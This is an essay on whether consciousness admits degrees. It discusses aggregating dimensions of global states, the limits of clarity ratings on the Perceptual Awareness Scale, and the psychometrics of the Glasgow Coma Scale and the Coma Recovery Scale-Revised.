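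Economies also show the limits of the argument. A country with steady growth, stable prices and plenty of jobs has a healthier economy than one with a collapsing currency and mass unemployment. Lee's point about health applies here too. The fact that consciousness has many dimensions cannot by itself show that nobody is more conscious than anybody else.

McKilliam rejects accounts of global states that define a person's level of consciousness by the range of things she is experiencing or could experience. An experienced meditator might be highly alert while experiencing very little. If a treatment gave a brain-injured patient back every kind of experience but left her unable to direct her attention or act on what she perceived, her doctors would not think they had restored her to normal. Dream researchers likewise distinguish lucid dreams from others mainly by how far the dreamer can control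 what she does in the dream, rather than by how much she experiences.

Vividness is no better as a measure of a person's level of consciousness. If the level depended on her clearest experience, a patient in a vegetative state with one perfectly clear pain would be as conscious as a healthy person who is awake. The level can't be how awake someone is either, since dreamers suggest that people can be conscious while asleep, and vegetative patients suggest that people can be awake without being conscious.

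McKilliam concludes that a global state determines which of a creature's consciousness-related capacities are currently active, and is not itself an experience. This explains why global states tend to exclude one another while different contents can occur together, a difference Bayne describes in the interview *How to study consciousness as a natural phenomenon* (Bayne, Bucci and Koroma, 2019). A person can hear a trumpet while tasting ice cream, but nobody is fully alert and mildly sedated at the same time.

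Dolphins are a difficult case because one side of a dolphin's brain can sleep while the other is awake. Bayne sees two options. Either only the whole animal has a global state, or each hemisphere has its own. He finds problems with both. Researchers would have to choose between them before they could score a dolphin on a scale of consciousness.

### Three states and two scores

Suppose researchers had decided what to score. They rate each state from 1 to 5 on *range* (how much gets into experience) and *use* (how much the person can do with it). The scores below are invented. The last three columns show the totals with equal weights, with range counting double, and with use counting double.

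| State | Range | Use | Equal weights | Range double | Use double |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dreaming | 4 | 1 | 5 | 9 | 6 |
| Light sedation | 2 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 8 |
| Deep sedation | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |

Deep sedation comes last in every column, and would with any positive weights, because it never scores higher than another state on either dimension and scores lower on at least one. Dreaming and light sedation tie at equal weights, and otherwise their order depends on which dimension counts double. If range has weight *r* and use has weight *u*, dreaming scores 4*r* + *u* and light sedation scores 2*r* + 3*u*, so dreaming is ahead exactly when *r* is greater than *u*.

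We could also multiply range by use instead of adding them, which gives dreaming 4 and light sedation 6. Similarly, a rectangle measuring 4 metres by 1 and one measuring 2 metres by 3 both have a perimeter of 10 metres, but their areas are 4 and 6 square metres. A farmer needs the perimeter to buy fence and the area to buy grass seed. Perimeter and area each have a fixed formula, as do momentum and kinetic energy, but no known law determines whether we should add range and use, multiply them or do something else.

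In the interview, Bayne also calls the levels account "pretty obviously hopeless", because two people can be in different global states without differing in how conscious they are. This refutes the view that a global state is nothing but a level. But consciousness could still come in amounts, just as area does even though rectangles of different shapes can have equal areas. Páleník reports Lee's similar warning that a thing with many dimensions may have a one-dimensional property, as a solid has a volume.

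### How many ways of combining are allowed

D’Ambrosio and Hedden (2023), in *Multidimensional Adjectives*, study words such as "healthy" and "athletic", and suggest that "conscious" may belong with them. They use the term *aggregation function* for a rule that takes the positions of things on each dimension and returns an overall order. A rule is *admissible* if neither the meaning of the word nor the context rules it out. There are three possibilities:

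- No rule is admissible. The word is then incoherent when people use it for overall comparisons, though they can still compare things in one respect at a time.
- Exactly one rule is admissible. Comparisons are then sharp, because that rule gives the correct order.
- Several rules are admissible. Comparisons are then vague wherever the rules disagree.

A comparison is definitely true if it holds under every admissible rule, definitely false if it fails under every admissible rule, and otherwise neither. If the admissible rules are the three sets of weights in the table, it is definitely true that a dreamer is more conscious than someone under deep sedation, but neither definitely true nor definitely false that she is more conscious than someone under light sedation.

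Páleník describes the three outcomes in terms of order. If there is no admissible rule, conscious states have no overall order. If there is one, they may have a complete order, in which every pair is ranked. If there are several, they have a partial order that ranks only the pairs on which all the rules agree. Dreaming, light sedation and deep sedation would have a partial order, with deep sedation ranked below the other two and those two unranked relative to each other.

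D'Ambrosio and Hedden treat vagueness and incompleteness as separate matters. Each set of weights in the table ranks all three states, allowing for ties. So on every admissible rule, one of the two women is at least as conscious as the other, but which one depends on the rule. An order could also be incomplete without being vague. Suppose that, on the only admissible rule, one state is at least as conscious as another exactly when it scores at least as high on every dimension. Dreaming and light sedation would then definitely be unranked. D'Ambrosio and Hedden doubt that ordinary comparisons work like this, since the rule would leave two people unranked whenever each was ahead in some respect, however small.

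They suspect that most such comparisons are vague. They ask us to imagine Bill, who has strong muscles and bones but a mediocre heart, and a series of women whose muscles and bones are all somewhat weaker than his. The first woman's heart is worse than Bill's, and each later woman's is slightly better than the one before, until the final woman's is excellent. The first woman is clearly less healthy than Bill and the final one is clearly at least as healthy, but no single woman seems to mark the change. The same could happen if we compared a patient with a dreamer while an anaesthetist slowly lightened the patient's sedation. The patient would clearly be less conscious than the dreamer at first, but the comparison would later become unclear.

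There is also a mathematical reason to expect more than one rule. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved a theorem about combining voters' preferences, and D'Ambrosio and Hedden apply it to dimensions. Suppose that each dimension gives only an order, with no way to compare a step on one dimension with a step on another. We might want a rule for combining them to meet these conditions:

- It gives a complete and consistent order.
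- It works for every possible combination of positions on the dimensions.
- If one state is higher than another on every dimension, it is higher overall.
- The overall order of two states depends only on those two states.
- No single dimension always decides the result.

Arrow's theorem implies that no rule meets all of these conditions when there are at least two dimensions and three states. Adding up the scores in the table seems to avoid this result only because it uses the sizes of the numbers as well as their order. If 4 for dreaming meant only "higher than 2", we could replace it with 5. With equal weights, dreaming would then score 6 to light sedation's 5 instead of tying.

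One solution is to allow comparisons between steps on different dimensions, such as judging that going from 2 to 4 on range matters as much as going from 1 to 3 on use. Weighted sums then meet all of Arrow's other conditions, but infinitely many sets of weights would work. D'Ambrosio and Hedden therefore think that avoiding incoherence usually introduces vagueness.

The dimensions might also be measured on different types of scale. One could be a count, such as how many items a person can hold in mind, while another could give only an order, such as how clear the person's thoughts are. In *Multidimensional Concepts and Disparate Scale Types*, Hedden and Nebel argue that the threat that such dimensions cannot be combined at all depends on too restrictive a view of measurement, and that a more flexible view allows many ways of combining them. This only partly helps in ranking conscious states,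 because somebody would have to rule out each additional way of combining the scores.

### Many dimensions and circular rankings

A partial order is useful if it ranks many of the pairs that people care about. Páleník reports Lee's worry about "massive multidimensionality", which is that if consciousness varies in very many respects, hardly any state will be ahead of another in all of them. If the dimensions vary independently and there are no ties, one of two randomly chosen states will be ahead on every dimension about half the time when there are two dimensions, but only about once in 512 pairs when there are ten.

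The cluster view gives some reason to expect that many conscious states can be ranked, because it implies that a state high on one dimension will often be high on others. That would explain why alert waking and deep sedation are easy to rank. Dreaming is hard to rank because it separates features that usually occur together in waking life.

Rankings can also go round in a circle. Suppose that researchers avoid choosing weights and call one state more conscious than another if it is ahead on most dimensions. They add a third dimension, the ability to form lasting memories, and obtain the following invented rankings:

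| State | Range | Use | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dreaming | 1st | 3rd | 2nd |
| Delirium | 2nd | 1st | 3rd |
| Light sedation | 3rd | 2nd | 1st |

Dreaming ranks above delirium on range and memory, delirium ranks above light sedation on range and use, and light sedation ranks above dreaming on use and memory. Ranking the states by these comparisons gives an *intransitive* order. No set of numbers can represent it, because dreaming would need a higher number than delirium, delirium a higher number than light sedation, and light sedation a higher number than dreaming.

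Latham, Ellis and colleagues (2017), in *The Validation of Consciousness Meters*, worry that levels of consciousness may really be intransitive. If even one state used for testing ranked above a second, the second above a third, and the third above the first, no meter could match all the comparisons. They also point out that testing a theory of levels requires agreement about how conscious states are ordered, which is hard to reach.

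Most philosophers would attribute the circular ranking to the majority rule, not to consciousness. D'Ambrosio and Hedden note that few philosophers accept circular comparisons. They also see little reason to weight every dimension equally. Fairness may require counting voters equally, but it doesn't apply to dimensions such as range or memory. That is a good reason to reject the majority rule, but we would then have to choose weights again.

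### Choosing the dimensions and combining them

Páleník identifies two unsolved problems: selecting the dimensions of consciousness and combining them. She thinks selection comes first, and that nobody has an established way to decide what counts as a dimension. When Bucci and Koroma raised this with Bayne, he agreed that the 2016 paper had offered no clear guidelines, but said whether this was a flaw or a strength depended on one's perspective.

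Bayne recommends starting with cases, such as by asking why we think the vegetative state and the minimally conscious state are different global states. He suspects that any plausible answer will mention both the capacities a person has and the contents she can experience. This seems a sensible start, but people in different global states also differ in ways unrelated to experience. For example, muscles go slack during most vivid dreaming, and nobody would count that as a reduction in consciousness.

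Memory is a harder case. Some patients wake during surgery, and McKilliam notes that the most distressing cases are those in which they later remember it. He counts the ability to form memories as relevant to a person's global state. But if a patient was in agony for ten minutes and then forgot it, it isn't obvious that she was less conscious during those minutes than a patient who remembered. Both may have had the same experience, even though only one can recall it.

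Other researchers list different dimensions. Páleník describes a model called four-dimensional graded consciousness, whose dimensions are the quality of experience, how abstract its contents are, the physiological state of the brain, and function. She objects that its proponents give no strong argument that the list is complete. Another team looked for dimensions in brain scans and found three patterns, which they interpreted as awareness, sensory organisation and arousal. These patterns changed in different ways under the anaesthetics propofol and ketamine and in conditions including schizophrenia. But the scans might miss fast or small-scale activity that matters to experience, and the only normal waking state they covered was resting with closed eyes.

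Intelligence tests often measure how much a person can hold in mind, which some researchers equate with how much the person is conscious of. If this capacity were treated as a dimension of consciousness, people with lower test scores might be ranked as less conscious. Páleník urges great care with any such result, because many people tie moral status to consciousness.

She also expects any widely accepted model to be hierarchical, with broad dimensions such as sensory richness made up of narrower ones. This makes the two problems hard to separate. Suppose one laboratory scores range as a single dimension, while another scores sight and hearing separately and gives dreaming 4 and light sedation 2 on each. Both score use as before and weight every dimension equally. The first laboratory gets a tie at 5. The second puts dreaming ahead by 9 to 7, the same result as counting range twice.

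## Rating how clearly something was seen

Dreaming and light sedation are hard to compare partly because they differ in many ways at once. Vision researchers work with a much simpler case, in which a shape appears on a screen for a fraction of a second and a healthy, alert person rates how clearly she saw it. If consciousness comes in amounts, this kind of experiment is a good place to look for them.

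Many researchers collect these ratings with the Perceptual Awareness Scale, which Ramsøy and Overgaard (2004) introduced in *Introspection and subliminal perception*. They asked five participants to invent their own scale while looking at briefly shown shapes. The participants could have used two points or a hundred. Some started with six, then found that they couldn't say where one ended and the next began. All five settled on four. Overgaard and Sandberg (2021), in *The Perceptual Awareness Scale*, define the answers roughly like this:

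- No experience: not even a feeling that something might have appeared.
- Brief glimpse: a feeling that something was there, with no idea what.
- Almost clear experience: a blurry view, with some idea of what it was.
- Clear experience: a view of the whole thing, without any difficulty.

Beginners often confuse the first two ratings, because people tend to say they saw nothing when they saw something but couldn't tell what it was. Overgaard and Sandberg therefore recommend at least 40 practice trials, during which the experimenter sometimes stops to ask why the participant chose an answer.

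### What the ratings look like

Tagliabue, Mazzi and colleagues (2016) reported a typical result in *Early Local Activity in Temporal Areas Reflects Graded Content of Visual Perception*. Their images were so faint that people saw them only some of the time, and guessing would have been right on half the trials.

| Answer | Share of trials | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| No experience | 42.7% | 51.2% |
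| Brief glimpse | 22.7% | 72.8% |
| Almost clear | 22.9% | 85.7% |
| Clear | 11.8% | 95.8% |

People who reported no experience did no better than chance, and accuracy rose with every step up the scale, so the ratings are not random and their order makes sense. But the table doesn't show how far apart the experiences are. In percentage points, accuracy rises most at the first step, from no experience to a brief glimpse. The number of right answers for each wrong one goes from about 1 to 2.7, 6 and then 23, so by that measure the last step is the biggest. Neither measure is a better guide to the distances between experiences.

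In *Measuring consciousness*, Sandberg, Timmermans and colleagues (2010) compared the scale with two other measures. They showed 36 people a circle, square, diamond or triangle for between 16 and 192 milliseconds, followed at once by a mask, a figure made of all four shapes that makes the first one harder to see. Participants pressed a key to say which shape had appeared, and guessing would have been right 25% of the time. Twelve then rated how clearly they had seen the shape, twelve rated their confidence in their answer, and twelve bet between €5 and €20 of imaginary money on it.

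People were right 27.9% of the time when they gave the lowest clarity rating, 36.6% when they gave the lowest confidence rating, and 42.0% when they placed the lowest bet. Many researchers treat above-chance answers from people who claim to be guessing as a sign of unconscious perception. By that test, the bettors perceived far more unconsciously than the people who rated clarity, though both groups looked at the same shapes. The bettors mostly bet the minimum or the maximum, while people rating clarity often chose the middle answers. Whether seeing looks gradual or all-or-nothing therefore depends partly on what the experimenter asks.

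No answer on any of the scales corresponded to a fixed level of accuracy. When people reported a "brief glimpse", they tended to answer correctly more often if the shape had been shown for longer. "Almost clear" and "clear" never differed in accuracy, perhaps because an experience can keep getting clearer after it is good enough for the task. Overgaard and Sandberg also describe an experiment in which people testing the scale had trouble telling the two middle answers apart, so the researchers merged them. Four steps were convenient for the original participants, but other people looking at other images might prefer three.

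### How thermometers got out of the circle

Sandberg and colleagues preferred the clarity scale because its ratings predicted accuracy best and accuracy at its lowest rating was closest to chance. This assumes that a good measure of awareness should correlate with accuracy. To check that assumption, we would need to know how aware people were on each trial, which is what the scale was meant to measure.

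Philosophers of science call this the problem of coordination. We need a theory of how an instrument relates to a quantity before we can know that the instrument tracks it, but we need the instrument to test the theory. For example, we can't infer temperature from the height of mercury in a tube until we know how mercury expands as it warms, which is hard to find out without a thermometer.

*Calibration in Consciousness Science*, by the philosopher Matthias Michel, draws on Hasok Chang's history of thermometry to describe how physicists found a way around this problem. Early investigators began with thermoscopes, which showed changes in temperature but had no numbers. They checked these against their own sense of hot and cold. They knew touch was unreliable, but it was right often enough in ordinary cases for agreement with it to count in an instrument's favour.

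Investigators could then show that touch was sometimes wrong. If you hold one hand in warm water and the other in cold, then put both in lukewarm water, it feels cold to the first hand and hot to the second. The water can't be both, and a thermoscope didn't give conflicting results. The thermoscope was as good as touch where touch was reliable and better where it wasn't, so investigators could trust it more than touch, even though they had used touch to check it.

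Assigning numbers to temperature took more work. Thermometer makers marked where the liquid stood in freezing water and in boiling water, then divided the space between into equal steps. But alcohol and mercury expand differently, so two thermometers that agreed at both fixed points could disagree in the middle. Jean-André De Luc and Henri Victor Regnault spent years comparing thermometers made with different liquids, gases and kinds of glass, which largely settled which ones to trust.

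### What a clarity rating might track

Michel (2019) argues in *The Mismeasure of Consciousness* that nobody has solved the coordination problem for the Perceptual Awareness Scale. Most critics had objected that people report their experiences inaccurately. Michel's objection would apply even if every report were perfect, because the reports might be about something other than how conscious people are.

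Michel suggests that people's ratings depend on how intense and precise the *content* of their experience is, meaning what they experience. He compares treating this intensity and precision as an amount of consciousness to thinking that the experience of seeing green wallpaper is itself green, a mistake the philosopher J. J. C. Smart warned against. Similarly, someone can see a blurry triangle without being only blurrily conscious of it. Michel allows that consciousness of a content may also have levels, which may affect the ratings. But then any given rating could reflect the content, the level or both.

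The link between ratings and accuracy doesn't show that the ratings measure consciousness, because a sharp triangle is easier to identify than a faint one, however conscious one is of either. This problem also affects the search for the brain activity behind consciousness. The two main candidates are electrical signals, one at the back of the brain about 200 milliseconds after an image appears and one at the front about 100 milliseconds later. Most studies that use the scale favour the early signal. If Michel is right, the early signal might come from the brain building a clear image, and the later one from the person becoming conscious of it.

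Elizabeth Irvine argued that clarity ratings reflect confidence. Michel sets this aside because clarity and confidence scales give different results, as they did for Sandberg and colleagues. But this difference shows only that clarity ratings aren't *just* confidence ratings. The instructions in *Criterion placement threatens the construct validity of neural measures of consciousness* (2025) described a clear experience of a square as one with "No doubt in one's answer". A participant who follows these instructions has to consider her confidence as well as what she saw.

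The answers also depend on how much a person could make out. If a dazzling flash leaves her with no idea of its shape, it counts as a brief glimpse under the definitions above. A faint smudge that she can just recognise as a triangle ranks one step higher, as almost clear. The definitions therefore give recognising the object priority over brightness, but a scale that ranked the flash higher would describe both experiences just as accurately.

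*Four-Dimensional Graded Consciousness* (Jonkisz, Wierzchoń and Binder, 2017) offers an explanation of why the scales disagree, based on one of the four dimensions in its model, how abstract the contents of consciousness are. Seeing a face on a screen is the least abstract case. Being aware of how visible the face is, as a clarity rating requires, is more abstract, and being aware of one's confidence in having seen it is more abstract still. So people report different things on the clarity and confidence scales, and neither scale directly measures awareness of the face.

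This fits the results in the masking experiment. A participant with a vague impression of a triangle can report the impression without being confident enough to answer "triangle". The people who rated their confidence may have had the same experience as the others and answered a harder question about it, so the results don't show that they were conscious in a more advanced way while they looked at the shape.

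Schmidt and Biafora (2023), in *A theory of visibility measures in the dissociation paradigm*, show how an experiment could rule out the possibility that all these reports depend on a single underlying amount of awareness. Suppose that more awareness never makes either of two reports less common. Then no change in awareness can make one report more common and the other less. If an experiment finds that pattern, at least two things must be varying.

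Schmidt and Biafora find this pattern in another team's experiment, in which 24 trained observers described masked squares and diamonds. As the researchers lengthened the delay before the mask from 24 to 84 milliseconds, observers more often reported that the shape seemed to rotate into a mask of a different shape, and less often that it seemed to expand. A single amount of awareness that made both reports more common could not explain this result. Clarity might still be one thing, though, because the observers were reporting particular effects rather than overall clarity.

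### More awareness, or a clearer thing to be aware of

Someone sees a lorry through fog. She might be less conscious of it than she would be on a clear day, or she might be fully conscious of a foggy-looking lorry. Peter Fazekas and Morten Overgaard, a co-inventor of the scale, take the first view. According to Páleník, they hold that awareness of a single content varies in three ways:

- Intensity, which they link to the strength of the brain's response.
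- Specificity, which they link to how little that response varies.
- Stability over time, which they link to how long it lasts.

Bayne, Hohwy and Owen take the second view. They accept that the woman's perception is degraded but say the degradation is in what she perceives. She has a point of view on the foggy scene just as fully as on a clear one. This argument applies the Determinacy Objection to one object instead of a person's whole condition.

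Both sides can describe everything the woman would report, and both predict that she will rate the lorry as less clear than usual. They disagree about whether to count the fog in her experience as part of her consciousness, and more ratings of the same kind won't settle that.

Overgaard and Sandberg reply that Michel never defines the "levels of consciousness" he says the scale fails to measure. They think his criticism depends on something like a higher-order theory, according to which a mental state is conscious because the person is in some way aware of being in it. On such a theory, a person can be strongly aware of a weak perception. Overgaard and Sandberg prefer to think of an experience as made up of its perceptual qualities. When we look at someone far away, the face is a blur, but the person's position, outline and perhaps the colour of their clothes are clear and steady. On their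 view, the experience is rich in some respects and poor in others, and we don't need to add a separate amount of awareness to describe it.

This is a reasonable answer if experiences are built that way. But it relies on a theory of consciousness to defend the scale, so the scale can't independently support that theory. Overgaard and Sandberg acknowledge a similar limit. They assume that people have privileged access to their own experiences, and they say that no method can test its own assumptions.

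Their view also leads back to the problem of combining dimensions, since one image may be intense but vague and another faint but precise.

### Whether calibration can produce amounts

Michel's later article, which discusses thermoscopes, is much more hopeful. He answers sceptics, including Irvine, who say that scientists can never check people's reports of their experiences because they have nothing else to check them against. His answer rests on two principles that are plausible in most cases. The better someone sees a thing, the more likely she is to be conscious of it, and people can usually tell whether they are conscious of something.

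Suppose a large picture of a squirrel appears on a screen for three seconds at a time, and a woman presses a button whenever she sees it. Her accuracy is surely a good guide to whether she is conscious of the squirrel. Accuracy is a bad guide in blindsight, where patients guess well while saying that they see nothing. A method based on reports could match accuracy in the first case and what patients say in the second. If so, it would be better than accuracy alone, just as the thermoscope was better than touch.

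Researchers can also correct for known biases. For example, people may bet low because they hate losing money, even when they saw the image fairly well. To test this, Stephen Fleming and Raymond Dolan asked participants whether a briefly shown string of letters was a word, then had them bet £5 or 50p on the answer. They worked out how an ideal bettor would behave, and how one who minded losses more than gains would. The participants behaved like the second. Other researchers later designed bets without losses.

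None of this requires consciousness to have amounts. Michel prefers the word "detection" because "measurement" implies a quantity. According to his first principle, someone who sees an image better is more *likely* to be conscious of it, which could be true even if she were always either fully conscious of it or not conscious of it at all. Fleming and Dolan did estimate a quantity for each person, but that quantity was loss aversion.

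Ratings of clarity are at about the stage the thermoscope was in the history of the thermometer. Going further would require something like fixed points and equal steps. Ramsøy and Overgaard suggested "nothing at all" and "completely clear" to their participants as end points, and the first might serve as a zero. The second is a poor substitute for the boiling point of water, because nobody can compare two people's clearest experiences directly, the way two thermometers can be compared by putting them in the same pan.

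Researchers might also be able to get equal steps by looking for trade-offs between exposure time and contrast, since increasing either makes a shape easier to see. These would be like the trade-offs between money and waiting in conjoint measurement. If they were consistent enough, they would give an interval scale of rated clarity. Michel's question would remain, though, because the scale's equal steps might be steps in how clear the content was.

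Even detection can depend on which answers people are allowed to give. In *Seeing without Seeing?*, Overgaard and colleagues (2008) tested GR, a blindsight patient. When they replaced yes-or-no answers with the four-point scale, her ratings in the "blind" part of her visual field rose and fell with her accuracy, as they did in the healthy part. Some of what looked like unconscious vision may have been faint conscious vision that she had been reporting as "not seen". If so, blindsight is weaker evidence of accuracy without consciousness than Michel's argument needs, though results from one patient may not hold for others.

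### Whether seeing well is part of being conscious

Michel (2026) and Schwitzgebel (2026) disagree about how to interpret the link between accuracy and awareness. In *Consciousness doesn't do that*, Michel uses "signal strength" for how well a person can tell one stimulus from another. A loud noise has a strong signal, while a faint pattern shown for a tenth of a second has a weak one. Michel argues that most methods of making people unconscious of an image also ruin the signal. If people then fail at a task, researchers often conclude that the task requires consciousness, although it may only require a usable signal.

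He recommends comparing conscious and unconscious perception at the same level of accuracy. One experiment did this with a blindsight patient, GY, by matching his accuracy in the blind and sighted parts of his visual field. GY's bets still fitted his accuracy less well in the blind part, which suggests judging one's own performance may be connected with consciousness. Hakwan Lau makes a similar case for matching in his 2022 book *In Consciousness We Trust*.

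In *Is Signal Strength a Confound in Consciousness Research?*, Schwitzgebel (2026) objects that matching might remove part of what researchers want to study. Someone who wants to know whether height helps in basketball shouldn't compare only people with equally long bones, since long bones are most of what makes people tall. Michel and Lau had replied to this analogy that consciousness and signal strength don't always vary together, as in blindsight. But Schwitzgebel points out that height and bone length don't always vary together either. People are a centimetre or two taller in the morning, because the tissue between the spine's bones gets squashed during the day. If we compared players only with themselves at different times of day, we would hold bone length fixed and miss nearly all the effect of height.

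Signal strength may be a component of consciousness or something separate that often accompanies it. Schwitzgebel argues that, on global workspace theory, being able to tell stimuli apart may be part of what it is for information to be conscious. Experiments that match accuracy would then also remove some of the difference in consciousness. He concludes that it would be circular to use evidence from these experiments against the theory, though he does not claim that the theory is true.

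In the comments, Michel asked readers to imagine an experimenter who made people "unconscious" of images by giving them glasses that blurred everything. Nobody would accept that as a test of unconscious vision, so anyone who thinks signal strength is only sometimes a confound needs a principled way to tell when it is. Lau also replied, adding that blindsight is nothing like a centimetre of height, since some patients get 80 to 90% of answers right while denying that they see anything.

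Schwitzgebel agreed with almost all of Michel's response, and Michel seems clearly right about the glasses. If the "unconscious" condition leaves people with no useful vision, it can't show what unconscious vision can do. The size of the gap in blindsight also makes it hard to believe that consciousness is almost entirely signal strength, the way height is almost entirely bone length. But signal strength could still be one component of consciousness, just as energy is part of being an extravert even though some energetic people are shy.

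Sandberg and colleagues counted the clarity scale's close link with accuracy as a strength. They were right if signal strength is part of consciousness, but if it is a confound, the link might mean that the scale mostly tracks how well people can tell shapes apart.

Ratings that differ between conditions when accuracy doesn't would be more informative. Schmidt and Biafora describe an experiment by Lau and Richard Passingham in which people identified masked squares and diamonds equally well in two conditions, but more often said they had seen the shapes in one condition than in the other. Accuracy can't explain that difference, so it is a better candidate for a difference in awareness. But it is a difference in how often people said they saw the shape, and it would look the same whether awareness on each trial came in degrees or was simply present or absent.

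## Adding up signs of awareness at the bedside

A healthy volunteer can say how clearly she saw a triangle, but a woman who has just come out of a crashed car may be unable to say anything. A paramedic has to judge her condition by whether she opens her eyes, makes a sound, or moves when someone presses hard on her fingernail. Hospitals turn signs like these into a single number, which doctors use to describe her to one another, decide on treatment and estimate her chances.

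### Three scores and thirteen totals

The neurosurgeons Graham Teasdale and Bryan Jennett published the Glasgow Coma Scale in 1974. It has three parts, and the patient gets a score on each for her best response:

| Score | Eyes | Speech | Movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | | | Obeys commands |
| 5 | | Oriented conversation | Reaches towards the source of pain |
| 4 | Open on their own | Confused conversation | Bends the arm normally in response to pain |
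| 3 | Open to sound | Isolated words | Bends the arm abnormally |
| 2 | Open to pain | Sounds only | Straightens the arm |
| 1 | Stay shut | None | None |

Reith, Lingsma and colleagues (2017), in *Differential effects of the Glasgow Coma Scale Score and its Components*, explain that researchers soon gave each response a number to store the results in a data bank. They also added up the three numbers, and doctors increasingly used the total instead of describing the responses. By convention, a total of 13 to 15 means a mild head injury, 9 to 12 a moderate one and 3 to 8 a severe one.

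There are 4 × 5 × 6 = 120 possible sets of scores but only 13 totals, from 3 to 15. Only one set adds up to 3 and only one to 15, but three sets add up to 4 and eighteen to 9.

Imagine two patients who each score 8 on the Glasgow Coma Scale. The man's eyes are open, he groans, and his arms straighten stiffly when a doctor causes him pain (4 + 2 + 2). The woman's eyes are shut and she makes no sound, but she squeezes the doctor's hand when asked (1 + 1 + 6). In *Diagnosing Level of Consciousness*, Bodien, Barra and colleagues (2021) matched each of the scale's 120 combinations of scores to the diagnosis suggested by its most advanced sign. By their rules, the man's responses fit the vegetative state. The woman's fit the upper part of the minimally conscious state, because she seems to understand language.

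They then applied these rules to 39,348 assessments of 2,455 people with head injuries. None of the 654 assessments with a total of 8 fitted a coma, although some researchers define coma as a total of 8 or less. About 5% fitted the vegetative state and 95% the minimally conscious state. These were not bedside diagnoses, and the Glasgow scale omits important signs such as following a moving object with the eyes, so some of the "vegetative" patients may have been conscious too. Bodien and colleagues had to exclude nearly 29,000 other assessments because a breathing tube prevented the patient from speaking.

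Patients with the same total can have very different chances of survival. Healey, Osler and colleagues (2003), in *Improving the Glasgow Coma Scale score*, studied 204,181 injured people. A patient with a total of 4 has scored 2 on one part of the scale and the minimum on the other two. Of these patients, 52% survived if the extra point came from movement, 73% if it came from making sounds, and 81% if it came from opening their eyes. Reith and colleagues found similar differences among about 54,000 patients with head injuries, at every total from 4 to 14 except 6 and 7.

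Even so, adding the scores together loses little information. In the largest of Reith and colleagues' three datasets, the separate scores reached 21.1% on a standard index of how well they predicted death, and the total reached 20.2%. This is probably because the signs tend to occur together. Someone who can hold a conversation can nearly always open her eyes and move on request, and about a quarter of the 120 combinations never occurred in Bodien and colleagues' data. When the features of a cluster occur together, their total contains most of the information in the full list.

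But a point means different things at different places on the scale, so the steps are not obviously equal. Reith and colleagues found that the total mainly reflects how patients move between 3 and 7, and their eyes and speech from about 8 to 12. Of the patients with a total of 14, 73% had lost the missing point because they were confused. So a patient who goes from 4 to 5 usually shows a different reflex in the arm, while going from 14 to 15 usually means the patient now knows where they are.

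The survival figures don't show which patients were more conscious, either. About 10% of Reith and colleagues' patients with a perfect score of 15 died, largely because one dataset included many people with serious injuries elsewhere in the body.

### Why doctors diagnose from single signs

To find out whether a patient is conscious at all, specialists use a longer examination, the Coma Recovery Scale–Revised. Giacino, Kalmar and Whyte (2004), in *The JFK Coma Recovery Scale-Revised*, tested it on 80 patients in vegetative and minimally conscious states. It has six subscales:

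| Subscale | Top score | Lowest-scoring sign of the minimally conscious state |
|---|---|---|
| Hearing | 4 | Moves on command, repeatedly (3) |
| Vision | 5 | Fixes the eyes on an object (2) |
| Movement | 6 | Reaches towards the source of pain (3) |
| Mouth and speech | 3 | Says a recognisable word (3) |
| Communication | 2 | Answers yes-or-no questions, but unreliably (1) |
| Arousal | 3 | None |

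The highest subscale scores add up to 23. Because each subscale starts at zero, there are 5 × 6 × 7 × 4 × 3 × 4 = 10,080 possible combinations of scores and 24 possible totals.

The diagnosis depends on the patient's most advanced sign, not on the total score. Suppose a man turns towards sounds (2), blinks at a sudden threat (1), pulls his hand away from a pinch (2), makes noises (2) and opens his eyes without prompting (2). His total is 9, but his diagnosis is vegetative state because the standard criteria treat all of these responses as possible without awareness. Suppose a woman only opens her eyes without prompting (2) and follows a moving mirror with them (3). Her total is 5, but her diagnosis is minimally conscious state because the criteria count following the mirror as a sign of awareness.

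When a diagnosis can rest on a single sign, a doctor who misreads one glance can get it wrong. Caselli, Pellicciari and colleagues, in *Advancing from Item-Level to Total Score-Based diagnosis*, therefore propose diagnosing from the total score instead. In 727 assessments of 380 patients, diagnoses from the total agreed well with diagnoses from single signs. The total did best when they compared it with a stricter rule that required more than one subscale to point to the same diagnosis.

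Using the total in this way makes sense even if consciousness doesn't come in degrees. Three fingerprints can make a detective surer than one would that a suspect was in the room, but they don't mean the suspect was there to a greater degree.

### What a Rasch model tests

The best evidence that a coma scale measures one quantity comes from a statistical model that the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch devised. It places patients and test items on the same line. A patient's position represents how much of the measured thing she has, and an item's position represents how difficult it is. As Mateen, Horton and Playford (2022) explain in *Psychometric analysis of the Glasgow Coma Scale and its sub-scale scores*, the model assumes that a patient's chance of giving a response depends only on these two things. For an item that she either passes or fails,

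log(*P* / (1 − *P*)) = θ − *b*,

where *P* is her chance of passing, θ is her position and *b* is the item's difficulty. If θ and *b* are equal, she passes half the time. If she is one unit above the item, the odds are about 2.7 to 1 in her favour, or 73%. At two units they are about 7.4 to 1, or 88%. Each extra unit multiplies the odds by the same amount, whatever the item. Where an item has several possible scores, the model gives each step up its own difficulty.

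This is closely related to conjoint measurement. The patient's position and the item's difficulty correspond to money and waiting in the example of the woman choosing between rewards. If they contribute separately to the result, researchers can put both on an interval scale. The data can also show that they don't contribute separately. For example, if one group of patients did better than another at following objects but worse at responding to sounds, no single position for each group could explain both results.

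The Glasgow scale fails this test. Mateen and colleagues had records of 321,203 injured people in England and Wales, but most had a total of 3 or 15, which gives no information about which responses are harder. The scores of the 48,417 people in between fitted the model badly, as did those of a random sample of 500 of them. On all three parts of the scale, some scores didn't mark a distinct step. Even after merging these with neighbouring scores, Mateen and colleagues found little reason to treat the total as an interval scale. Differences in how paramedics and hospital staff score patients may explain some of the misfit.

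The Coma Recovery Scale–Revised does much better. In *Can we scientifically and reliably measure the level of consciousness*, La Porta and colleagues (2013) assessed 129 Italian patients twice each and found that the scores fit one dimension well. They had to adjust the vision subscale because patients at the same overall position scored differently on it depending on the cause of their brain damage. They published a table for converting totals into interval measures, which they say "satisfy all the principles of scientific measurement".

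Gerrard, Zafonte and Giacino (2014) reached a similar conclusion with 180 patients in rehabilitation. They used factor analysis, a method for finding hidden variables that could explain why some scores rise and fall together. One variable was enough to explain the pattern, and all the subscales seemed to reflect it about equally.

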